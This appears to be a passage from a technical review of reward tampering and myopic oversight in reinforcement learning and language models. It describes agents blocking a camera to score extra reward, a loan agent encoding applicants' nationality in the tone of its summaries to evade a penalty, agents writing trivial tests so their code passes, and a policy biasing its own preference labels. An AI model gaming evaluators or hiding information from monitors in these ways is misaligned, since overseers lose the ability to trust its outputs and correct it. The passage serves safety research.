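Suppose the model overrates tampering by 1.5 points in the two-action problem, where true approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering. If the policy picks each action half the time, the average decoupled update changes from −0.25 to 0.25 × (1.5 − 1) = +0.125, so training makes tampering more likely. The offset of 10 has no effect on this average. These figures come from a hand calculation, not an experiment.

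In general, training favours tampering when the approval model overrates it, relative to the better action, by more than the difference in true approval between the two. Penalising tampering in the evaluator's training increases that difference, so the model can make larger errors before training favours tampering. This benefit remains under decoupling.

### Actions that raise their own scores

A self-aggrandizing action, which raises only the scores for queries about itself, falls between these cases. Suppose the extra 10 points appear only if the agent both takes and asks about tampering. If p is the probability of tampering, queries about tampering return 10p points on average, while queries about work always return 1. The average decoupled update is then

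p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is negative when p is below 0.1 and positive when p is above it. The table compares the average updates for each fault, again calculated by hand.

| Fault in the score | Coupled, p = 0.5 | Decoupled, p = 0.5 | Decoupled, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.048 |
| Tampering adds 10 to every score | +2.25 | −0.25 | −0.048 |
| The model overrates tampering by 1.5 | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.024 |
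| Tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering | +2.25 | +1.00 | −0.024 |

Training reinforces tampering once p exceeds the gap in true approval divided by the size of the boost. If tampering added 100 points to its own score instead of 10, that threshold would be 0.01.

The calculation supports Uesato and colleagues' suggestion that decoupling may still protect against such actions while they are rare. On average, tampering that starts below the tipping point becomes rarer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting policy. A random policy with two actions starts at p = 0.5, well above the tipping point, whereas one with 20 actions starts at 0.05.

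Chance can also carry the policy over the tipping point. At p = 0.09, the agent tampers and queries tampering in the same step about once in 120 steps, which adds 9.1 to θ before scaling. With a learning rate of 0.1, one such update raises p to about 0.20. At p = 0.01, the same coincidence occurs once in 10,000 steps and raises p only to about 0.027. A designer could reduce these jumps, while leaving the tipping point at 0.1, by having the approval model score both actions at every step. At p = 0.09, each act of tampering would then add about 0.74 to θ before scaling, instead of occasionally adding 9.1.

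An action could also be self-aggrandizing if it changes what an approval model reads. Suppose the model reads the user's notes after the assistant has acted. An assistant that recommends a game and adds a note praising games could raise the model's score for games but not for anything else.

### An evaluator that favours tampering

Decoupled approval teaches the agent to do what the evaluator ranks highest, even if that includes tampering. Uesato and colleagues encountered this problem in a second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, where the avatar collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. For the results below, they trained the Q-network with a penalty for tampering.

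| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 68% | 1.6 |
| Secure reward | 1% | 14.1 |
| Coupled Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL without correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Coupled policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |

Every agent trained on approval tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, whether or not its queries were decoupled. When the researchers used a tampering-agnostic evaluator in this task, both the evaluator's own policy and the agents trained on its scores tampered often, though they give no figures for those runs. The evaluator gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its preferred routes may just have happened to run into them.

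The low tampering rates in Seek-Avoid were therefore due mostly to the choice of evaluator. The researchers also credit the evaluator, but are unsure how it helped. The penalty may have removed the incentive to tamper under myopic approval, or it may only have made profitable tampering harder to find. It is also unclear from the returns whether decoupling helped. DA-QL earned 3.4 points more than coupled Q-learning, whose returns varied unusually widely between runs, while DA-PG earned slightly less than its coupled counterpart.

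Unlock Door is better evidence for decoupling because the secure-reward agent tampered in only 6 per cent of episodes even though its evaluator was tampering-agnostic. In a task where the best route runs through the blocks, a designer would need an evaluator that penalises moving them. Decoupling will not provide that penalty if nobody can recognise the tampering well enough to label it.

### How training exploits a fixed model's errors

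The two-action problem has only one error to exploit, but a model that scores many actions will overrate some of them, and training tends to find these. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models using *reward models*, networks that score a complete response to a prompt. If the response counts as a single action, the score works like approval for a one-step task.

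To have a known standard of truth, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised against the smaller models using reinforcement learning with PPO and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

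As optimisation continued, the score from the large model first rose and then fell, even though the small model's score continued to rise. The researchers call this *overoptimisation*. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy is unchanged and grows as its probabilities move away from those of the starting policy. If d is the square root of that divergence, these formulas fit the change in true reward R:

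Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly it reverses. Under best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain has disappeared at d = α/β.

Nothing in these experiments could corrupt the small model's score after it was produced, so model error alone caused the fall. Without corruption, the average DA-PG update equals the ordinary policy-gradient update, so decoupled queries should leave the curve roughly unchanged, although this prediction comes from the proof rather than a test.

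Random error alone would not normally produce a fall. If true approval and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is the observed gain multiplied by

Var(δ) / (Var(δ) + Var(e))

If the errors vary as much as true approval does, actions the model scores 4 points above the mean have true approval that averages 2 points above the mean. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still predicts a better action. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the labelled data, a model may learn to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds.

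More labels delayed the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped, while repeating the same labels four times in training did not. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

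They also warn that the formulas may fail once a policy can deliberately manipulate its evaluator, which their models could not do. In July 2026, agents looked for ways to fool an automated scorer at OpenAI, which suggests that this is now a practical concern.

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. Some later methods train a policy directly on the preference labels, so there is no fixed model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality.

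### How much optimisation the labels can support

A designer with a fixed number of labels needs to know when to stop optimising. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and σ the standard deviation of true rewards, the gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2ρM)})

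where ρ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The model behind the formula treats true rewards as independent draws from a normal distribution, so the labels give no information about responses outside the comparisons. The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which grows very slowly with m. The divergence K similarly limits the gain by restricting how far the policy can concentrate on its preferred responses. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the useful data, further optimisation cannot raise the limit on the gain and may exploit the approval model's errors.

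Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and learned models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the learned models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. A curve based on √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best true reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95 to 96 per cent when noise changed a third of the labels.

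If the gain were proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 labels would raise it by about 40 per cent. The diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula, because a curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model, and slightly better with noisy labels. The study used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, without policy training or human judges.

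These results suggest that Unlock Door was an easy case for the approval model. Its evaluator had learned from plenty of true rewards, and an avatar has far fewer possible actions than a language model has possible responses. A designer who replaced that evaluator with a model trained on human labels would also need to decide when to stop training the policy, ideally by checking it against new labels that the agent could not influence.

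### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new labels on the policy's current behaviour and retrain the model. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, Gao and colleagues predict that retraining after each round adds βd log k to the final true reward. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, that k is not too large, and that new labels correct the model's errors. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examined how a policy can influence those labels by producing the responses that people compare.

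A comparison between two responses records which one people preferred, but not why. If a policy's good responses share an irrelevant feature that its bad ones lack, people will choose the responses with that feature. A reward model trained on their choices may then learn to reward the feature as well as the quality. Any resulting error in the agent's feedback comes from the model. The corruption functions from the earlier theory do not describe this case, because nobody has deceived the judges or altered their labels.

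Hahm and colleagues deliberately built such a policy from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. They trained it to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a helpful, safe response that repeatedly mentioned "AI" or a poor, often harmful one that did not mention it. They then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, and paired the best with the worst.

In 41.2 per cent of the pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", while in 0.1 per cent only the rejected response did. Twenty human judges gave similar results, at 36.1 and 1.3 per cent. When the content was otherwise similar, GPT-4.1, the judge, usually preferred the response without the keyword, so it did not favour the keyword itself. But a reward model trained on the pairs preferred the response with the keyword in 76.9 per cent of such cases.

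Reinforcement learning with PPO raised the share of the policy's responses that mentioned "AI" from 19.4 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20 to 60 per cent. It also amplified nine other biases built into separate policies, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and statements in favour of the AI's own survival. In a version without the trigger phrase, best-of-16 sampling still raised the rate of "AI" mentions from 45.4 to 97.2 per cent.

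The researchers tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM is meant to discard information irrelevant to the preference, WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial pairs to separate quality from irrelevant features. The table shows the results with PPO. The win rate compares the quality of responses with those of the original policy.

| Reward model | Highest share of responses with "AI" | Win rate |
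|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

WARM did not reduce the bias. RRM and InfoRM slowed its growth, but the responses also improved much less. With best-of-n sampling, the bias rose with all three.

Repeated retraining had a similar drawback. The researchers ran five rounds, each time adding labels on the previous round's best policy and then retraining the original policy. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, both responses mentioned "AI" in 64.5 per cent of the pairs, so those comparisons no longer rewarded the keyword. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round. Retraining can therefore correct an error the policy introduced, but here it took several rounds, during which an agent acting in the world could have done harm.

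The rise to almost 100 per cent depended partly on the policy. When Hahm and colleagues used the biased pairs to train reward models for two ordinary language models, PPO raised the keyword rate from 10 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. These rates were measured at the point of highest quality, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures, but they suggest a much weaker effect. It is not known whether the link between quality and bias would arise in ordinary training.

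### Whether decoupled queries would help

Decoupled queries would not prevent this. The agent draws its query action independently of its taken action but from the same policy, so the queried responses would still mention "AI" when they were good and omit it when they were bad. Counterfactual oversight would not be enough either, because it protects the judge from influence but does not change which responses she sees.

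Designers could instead collect labels on responses from other sources, or on matched responses that differ only in the suspected feature. This would help the model learn what people value, but an accurate model may not be enough. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, and each scored the response without "AI" higher in most matched pairs. Best-of-n sampling with these models still made "AI" more frequent, because the policy's better responses usually contained it and sampling can only choose among the responses the policy generates. Reinforcement learning might eventually find good responses without the keyword, but the researchers tested the independent models only with best-of-n.

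Decoupling could also help when the agent corrupts the labels used for retraining. Suppose an assistant's action puts its user in a mood that raises all her ratings. If she rates only what it has just done, the new approval model will learn that this action is good. Having her rate independently drawn actions would avoid this error.

That benefit depends on how the designers combine the labels. If the policy changes between rounds, a model trained on all the labels together can have the same confounding as uncorrected DA-QL. To prevent this, the designers would have to give rare queries more weight or ask about every action equally often in each round. Both fixes rely on the corruption affecting all ratings alike, so they would not correct labels from a user the assistant had persuaded to value games.

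## When approval is computed from simulated outcomes

An approval model has to account for an action's consequences. A designer could train it on people's forecasts, or have it simulate the consequences and score them. The simulation may well be more accurate than a person, but an accurate forecast of the agent's feedback includes whatever the agent could gain by corrupting that feedback.

Myopic training on immediate ratings discouraged the assistant from pestering its user for access to her rating form, because the gain came only the next day. If an approval model simulates both days and adds up the discounted ratings, it scores the request at 8 points, the same value that ordinary training gave the whole plan. A myopic agent may then learn to make the request, because the immediate score, which is still all it maximises, now includes the next day's gain. If the user judged the request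 herself, she would probably see no use in it and score it low, even if she never guessed the plan.

Approval is *outcome-dependent* when it is based on what happened after the action, or on what a simulation predicts would happen. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of such approval on myopic agents as part of their work on MONA.

### Forecasts in place of outcomes

A MONA agent picks the action with the highest sum of two scores:

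π(s) = argmax over a of { r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a) }

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the environment, which is often zero until the agent finishes the task. The *non-myopic approval* r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. This estimate should not depend on observing what the action led to.

Decoupled approval does not restrict how the evaluator reaches a score. It relies instead on querying the evaluator about actions drawn independently of the one the agent takes. MONA scores the action the agent has just taken, as coupled approval does, so it leaves the single-step incentive to tamper in place. It protects against longer plans through myopia and by keeping observed outcomes out of the approval. A designer could use both safeguards by asking for forecasts about independently drawn actions, but none of the MONA experiments combines them.

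Good forecasts can make a myopic agent very capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r_A is the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. However, "optimal" here means optimal for the environment's reward, so if a hack earns the most reward, a perfect forecast of that reward will favour every step towards the hack. Filan (2025), in a podcast interview with David Lindner, a DeepMind researcher who worked on MONA, pointed out that using the reward's Q-function as approval amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

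The Q-network in Unlock Door did not have this problem because it was trained on a reward that nothing could corrupt. A Q-network trained on corruptible ratings could learn to give high approval to actions that corrupt those ratings, even if it runs no simulation when scoring them.

### The loan experiment

In the Loan Application experiment, an agent based on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash decided whether applicants should get a $5,000 loan. It first read an application and summarised the relevant facts. It then saw only its summary and answered "accept" or "reject". The designers wanted it to ignore nationality, so a separate, frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model rated each summary for references to nationality, and the agent lost up to one point for them.

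Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that an agent that ignored nationality would score lower. They labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. As a result, nationality always agreed with the labels, while cash flow agreed with them 70 per cent of the time. A decision that matched the label earned 1 point and any other decision lost 1 point. An agent that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that used nationality could average 1.

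The researchers trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, using the same scores and five random seeds for each. Under ordinary training, the reward for the decision also reinforced the summary that led to it. These agents scored above 0.4 and were almost never penalized, because they conveyed nationality through tone. The summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 described a very low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an otherwise identical English applicant warned of very little disposable income.

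To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers swapped each applicant's nationality and left everything else unchanged, including the label. The ordinary agents' scores dropped sharply, while the MONA agents' scores, which had reached about the best possible without using nationality, hardly changed.

The rating model's judgements seem to have contributed little to this result. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so it rewarded references to nationality. The ordinary agents still encoded nationality in the tone rather than mentioning it, probably because the language model already tended not to mention it. MONA did better mainly because the reward for the decision never reached the summary.

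### Why a frozen decision-maker is still worth influencing

Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the rating model's approval with the result of a *roll-out*, playing the episode through to its end. A frozen model read the agent's summary and made a decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Although the agent's training was still myopic, it soon learned again to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Swapping applicants' nationalities changed its results, as it had before.

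Freezing the decision-maker fixes how it responds to a summary, but the agent still chooses the summary. Suppose, in an invented example, that the frozen model matches the labels 70 per cent of the time when it reads neutral summaries. Average approval, which is the match rate minus the mismatch rate, is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If summaries that sound worried about English applicants raise the match rate to 85 per cent, average approval rises to 0.7, and training favours the slanted summaries. Freezing only prevents the two models from developing a private code together, and the agent doesn't need one because a language model already associates worried wording with refusal.

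Another measurement supports this explanation. The researchers gave summaries from the main experiment to a frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash model and calculated how much of the agent's reward was lost when that model made the decision instead. MONA agents lost about half, since they had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries. For ordinary agents, the loss was small at first and rose to a similar level by the end of training. Ordinary agents first learned to slant summaries in ways the untrained model already responded to, and later learned a code that worked best when they made the decision themselves.

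Farquhar and colleagues call the roll-out method conceptually related to decoupled approval because a policy other than the agent's completes the episode. But the method does not separate the query from the action taken, and adding that separation would not solve the problem. The frozen model would still read whichever summary the agent asked about, and the summary's wording would affect its score. The resulting error depends on the query, so it would not cancel.

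The outcome measure was also flawed. If the researchers had scored the simulated decisions by cash flow, a decision-maker that followed cash flow would have scored 1 and one that followed nationality only 0.4. Slanting the summaries by nationality would then have lowered their approval. Using simulated outcomes is therefore safe to the extent that the designer can score them correctly, and a designer who could score them reliably would have less need for approval.

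### Noisy forecasts and longer horizons

A human forecast avoids this problem but may be inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues studied the effect of inaccurate forecasts in Camera Dropbox, a grid, usually four by four cells, with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push only one box into the hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push in both. Each box earns 1 point and each step costs 0.01. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the second box is always worth more than the extra steps it takes.

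The researchers computed approval by taking the value of each state under a policy that solves the task as intended and adding random errors with a standard deviation of ε. They also varied the *optimisation horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count in the agent's choice. A horizon of one step is MONA, and a horizon covering the whole episode is ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent in these tests planned with a table of values instead of a neural network, but MONA also avoided the hack when the agent was a network trained by PPO.

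With accurate forecasts, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. Noisier forecasts made the myopic agent less reliable, and agents then needed a longer horizon to solve the task consistently. Even with large forecast errors, agents with some intermediate horizons performed well without hacking.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval at ε = 0.9, where a typical error was nearly as large as the reward for a box. In a version with four semi-translucent boxes, blocking the camera required one, two or three boxes, depending on the setup. The more boxes it required, the further ahead the agent could look without learning the hack. A designer who doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes must therefore choose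 the horizon cautiously.

These tests gave the overseer favourable conditions, because the forecasts came from the intended goal and the random errors were as likely to count against the hack as in its favour. A real overseer's errors may consistently favour actions that look useful, and averaging over many states would not remove such errors. A short horizon also does not rule out every long hack. If the first step of a hack scores well for some other reason, a myopic agent can learn it by accident and then exploit the position it has reached.

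### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| Construction | How the overseer reaches a score | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome with the overseer's policy | She imagines completing the task herself and asks whether the action would help | The agent cannot learn plans that she could not carry out |
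| Predicted value of the action | She judges how useful the action is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | An action may only look useful |
| A more powerful predictor | She asks a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without telling her that it comes from a hack |
| Simulated outcome with the overseer's policy | She completes the task in a simulator and uses the reward she gets | The agent may nudge her into completing a hack |
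| Simulated outcome with the agent's policy | The agent completes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Recreating reinforcement learning | The agent completes the task in the real environment | The agent can learn any hack that ordinary training would reinforce |

The frozen decision-maker is an example of the fourth construction, with the frozen model as the overseer. A trained approval model could belong almost anywhere in the table, depending on its labels. It imitates the second construction if it is trained on people's forecasts of how useful an action will be, but would be closer to the last two if it were trained on the total rewards of earlier episodes.

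Farquhar and colleagues expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have devised. They used it in their main language-model experiments, including one in which an agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list.

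Filan questioned how well this result would generalize, since ten trivial tests can all be correct and might score as well as ten thorough ones. Myopic training would then give the agent no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner agreed that in that case MONA would depend on the model's initial tendencies. He thought the scoring model had in practice also given more thorough tests higher scores, as a person might when something looks odd. MONA therefore works much better if the overseer scores the set-up for a hack lower than honest work, though she does not need to understand the hack.

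More knowledge can make an overseer less reliable, because she may approve of an action if she foresees its high reward but not the hack behind it. If she didn't foresee the reward, she would have no special reason to approve, and if she foresaw the hack as well, she could disapprove. In an example from Filan, an AI sets up another program or a company and instructs it to make a profit. The overseer can predict the profit but not how it will be made. Lindner thought people would seldom be in this position, but accepted that a prediction market could be, because some traders may notice a hack and bet on its success.

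The loan experiment compares only the second and fourth constructions, and Farquhar and colleagues leave a fuller comparison in realistic settings to future work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* examines the question in the gridworld, including approval from learned models. A literature search found no 2026 study that examines it with language models, so most of the ranking is still based on argument rather than experiment.

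### The case for simulated hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *RLHS*, a study of chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice right after the conversation can only rate what she expects from her purchase, and the chatbot can inflate her expectations. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates her decision and its result before asking for the rating.

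Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the chatbot falsely tells her that a particular television has it. If she rates the conversation immediately, she gives the lie a high score. In the simulation, she buys the television and finds that it lacks 8K. The simulation model does not rely on the chatbot's claims, so convincing her does not change whether the television has 8K. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation gives the chatbot no incentive to deceive, provided its errors are independent of the chatbot's answers.

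During training, a large language model played both the shopper and the simulator. Training on immediate ratings raised the chatbot's satisfaction scores but pushed shoppers' true utility below zero, while training on hindsight ratings raised both. The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. A participant's true utility was 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if the product did not meet their stated requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

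| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Participants liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome. This is strong evidence that simulated outcomes can stop a chatbot from misleading people about something they can later check.

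The shopping result is consistent with the loan experiment. In both cases a simulated decision-maker reads the agent's text, and the agent gains by influencing the decision. The chatbot did best by steering the shopper to a suitable product, because the simulation revealed whether the product met her needs. The loan roll-outs rewarded agreement with biased labels, so the agent did best by passing on the applicant's nationality.

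Farquhar and colleagues classify misleading advice of this kind as a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. They would rather address it with better oversight than with simulated outcomes, because they expect simulated outcomes to encourage multi-step hacks in much more capable systems. The shopping experiments do not test this concern, because each consultation was short and its result was easy to check. Liang and colleagues say that complex processes with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

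### Ngo's objection to myopic training

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2020 that myopic training has little benefit even without a simulator. To train an agent for long tasks, the overseer has to predict where its actions lead, and she may misjudge an imagined outcome just as she would a real one. Filan recounts Ngo's example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the finished book, which will be propaganda for AI. If she likes the book she imagines, because it fools her or because she expects it to sell, she approves of the paragraph, which rewards the first step of the plan.

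Ngo also made a mathematical point. Any approval function M(s, a) is the optimal Q-function for the reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of M(s′, a′)]

A non-myopic agent trained on this reward has the same best policy as a myopic agent trained on M. For example, if an action and the best action in the next state both have an approval of 8, the equivalent reward with γ = 0.9 is 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8. The best behaviour therefore depends on the judgements in M, and myopia by itself does not determine it. A designer can calculate the equivalent reward only after obtaining those judgements.

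MONA's developers concede part of this. Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee the agent will avoid them, since a model may pursue such plans for reasons other than its reinforcement learning. Lindner accepted that a policy that fools the overseer over many steps could be optimal even under myopic training. He argued that training is unlikely to find such a policy, because training makes small changes and the early steps of such a plan usually look odd or useless to the overseer. Rohin Shah, who later worked on MONA, replied to Ngo in 2020 that small errors in a reward function can cause catastrophic behaviour to be rewarded, whereas small errors in approval are unlikely to.

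Filan offered a counterexample, which he admitted was unrealistic. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees that it will put her in a good mood and that she will then approve of the AI's work, so she approves now. Each slightly stronger version earns a little more approval, so the AI can reach the hack through small changes. Lindner replied that the future outcome was leaking into her approval. He thought an overseer who watched a simulation of herself being won over this way would be more sceptical than one who had already taken the chemical.

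The loan experiment supports both sides. With identical scores, myopic agents ignored nationality and ordinary agents used it, so myopia made a difference. Once the approval came from roll-outs, myopia was no longer enough, as would be expected from Ngo's argument.

Keeping outcomes out of the approval may also limit what an agent can achieve, and nobody knows by how much. Filan suggested measuring this in the board game Go by training a myopic agent on position evaluations from a program that plays at a strong amateur level. Because winning at Go is easy to define, the agent's strength after training would show how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already exist.

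## Telling avoided tampering from failure to learn

An agent may have a low tampering rate because training removed the incentive to tamper, or because it never learned enough to tamper successfully. For example, an agent that stands still for a whole episode doesn't tamper. The two cases are especially easy to confuse when a learned model supplies the approval, since a poor model can leave the agent unable to do the task or to tamper.

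An independent researcher ran into this problem in March 2026 while extending Camera Dropbox, the grid where blocking a camera lets an agent push in two boxes instead of the intended one. The extension replaced the exact approval used in the original experiments with scores from a trained model, which is closer to what a designer would have in practice.

### Approval from two classifiers

The approval model consisted of two *logistic classifiers*, which are among the simplest trained models. Each one took the time step t, the state s of the four-by-four grid and a possible move a, added up these inputs with learned weights, and converted the sum into a probability. One classifier predicted intended behaviour and the other predicted hacking. The approval score was the difference:

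A(t, s, a) = P(intended | t, s, a) − P(hacked | t, s, a)

For example, a move that made the intended result 60 per cent likely and the hack 10 per cent likely would score +0.5. The researcher trained the classifiers on 512 or 2,048 samples from recorded episodes, and trained the agents with PPO using an optimisation horizon of one or four steps. In some versions, the researcher also *calibrated* the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities so that, for instance, events predicted at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.

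The table compares the best run with learned approval to the two main agents from the original work. The last figure in the "Neither" column comes from subtraction.

| Agent | Hacked | Intended | Neither | PPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | About 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | 88.1% | At most 3,072 |

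The first two rows come from result files that Farquhar and colleagues released with their code. The researcher recalculated the rates from these files without retraining the agents, so the figures confirm the recorded results but do not replicate the experiment.

### What the agent did in the other episodes

The best run with learned approval had an average true return of −0.363. True return in Camera Dropbox is the sum of +1 for the first box, −1 for any further box and −0.01 for each step, so an agent that wanders for all 50 steps without scoring gets −0.5.

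If 88.1 per cent of episodes ended that way, they contributed 0.881 × (−0.5) = −0.4405 to the average. The successful 11.9 per cent must then have contributed +0.0775, which means their average reward was about 0.65. The reward for a successful episode is 1 minus 0.01 per step, so these episodes lasted about 35 steps on average.

The reported return therefore fits an agent that usually did nothing useful and was slow when it succeeded. A competent agent should need far fewer than 35 steps, because no box starts more than two cells from the hole in either direction. An agent moving at random for 50 steps would also occasionally push a box into the hole, so the 11.9 per cent shows learning only to the extent that it exceeds an untrained agent's rate.

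Zero hacking is therefore much less impressive, because an agent this unskilled would almost never hack, whatever its training rewarded. If each box independently had a 12 per cent chance of going in, both would go in during only about 1.4 per cent of episodes, even if the agent didn't have to block the camera first.

### Three explanations for the missing hacks

Training may have stopped too early. 3,072 steps make up about 61 full-length episodes of 50 steps each, and the shortest runs, at 768 steps, had about 15. The original agents trained for the equivalent of 20,000 episodes. A fairer comparison would stop an agent with exact approval after the same number of steps. If it also solved only about 12 per cent of episodes, the short training would be enough to explain the result.

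The classifiers may instead have given the agent too little to learn from. Calibration does not prevent this. If 12 per cent of the recorded episodes showed intended behaviour, a classifier that gave every move a probability of 12 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would give the agent no reason to prefer one move over another, and more training would not help.

Camera Dropbox is small enough for a program to distinguish between these two explanations without running PPO. The agent and two boxes can be placed on the 16 cells in at most 3,360 ways, so the program can find the move that the learned approval favours in every state and then follow those moves. If that policy pushes one box into the hole, the classifiers were adequate and PPO needed more time, but if it wanders instead, the classifiers were inadequate.

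The third explanation is that myopic training on the learned scores restrained the agent. Testing this requires an agent that can already hack. Farquhar and colleagues ran such a test with exact approval by starting PPO from a policy that always hacked. MONA training replaced the hacking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent needed to learn the task from scratch. They plotted the best of three runs, but report that all three behaved similarly.

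The same test with learned approval would be much more informative than the 0.0 per cent in the table. If the agent stopped hacking and began to push in one box, the approval scores would have changed its behaviour as intended. If it stopped hacking and then wandered, the scores would have suppressed competent behaviour in general. If it kept hacking, the scores would have failed to restrain an agent that already knew how to hack.

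The second classifier is a hacking detector, because it lowers the score of moves that it associates with the hack. Even a successful agent might therefore have learned from this penalty rather than from the short horizon. Training another agent on the same scores with a horizon that covers the whole episode would show how much the short horizon contributed.

The researcher also attributes the result mainly to too little optimisation, and says that the classifiers may have been too weak to train any coherent policy. This is the most reasonable reading. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back, so the experiment gives almost no evidence that learned approval is safe and does not show that it fails.

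The study has other limitations. Most settings had only one run, and the best of several single runs tends to overstate what the method usually achieves. The new PPO program differed from the original, for example in how it scaled rewards, so the learned-approval agent and the reference agents differ in more than their approval. One person conducted the study, and language-model agents wrote and ran some of the code. The code and logs are public, but no one else is known to have rerun the study.

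The study also provides no direct evidence about decoupling. The agent received approval scores for the moves it made, and those scores reached it intact. Blocking the camera changes when the episode ends and how much environment reward the agent can collect, but it does not add an offset to the classifiers' scores, so independent queries would have had nothing to cancel.

### Checks for studies of tampering

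The same questions apply to any experiment that reports little tampering. The table lists seven checks and the result that would count as failing each one.

| Check | Result that counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| True return alongside the tampering rate | Tampering is rare, but the return is close to that of an untrained agent |
| A secure-reward baseline | The agent tampers clearly more often than one whose feedback cannot be corrupted, or earns much less |
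| A coupled baseline with the same approver | The coupled agent tampers just as rarely, so decoupling has no visible benefit |
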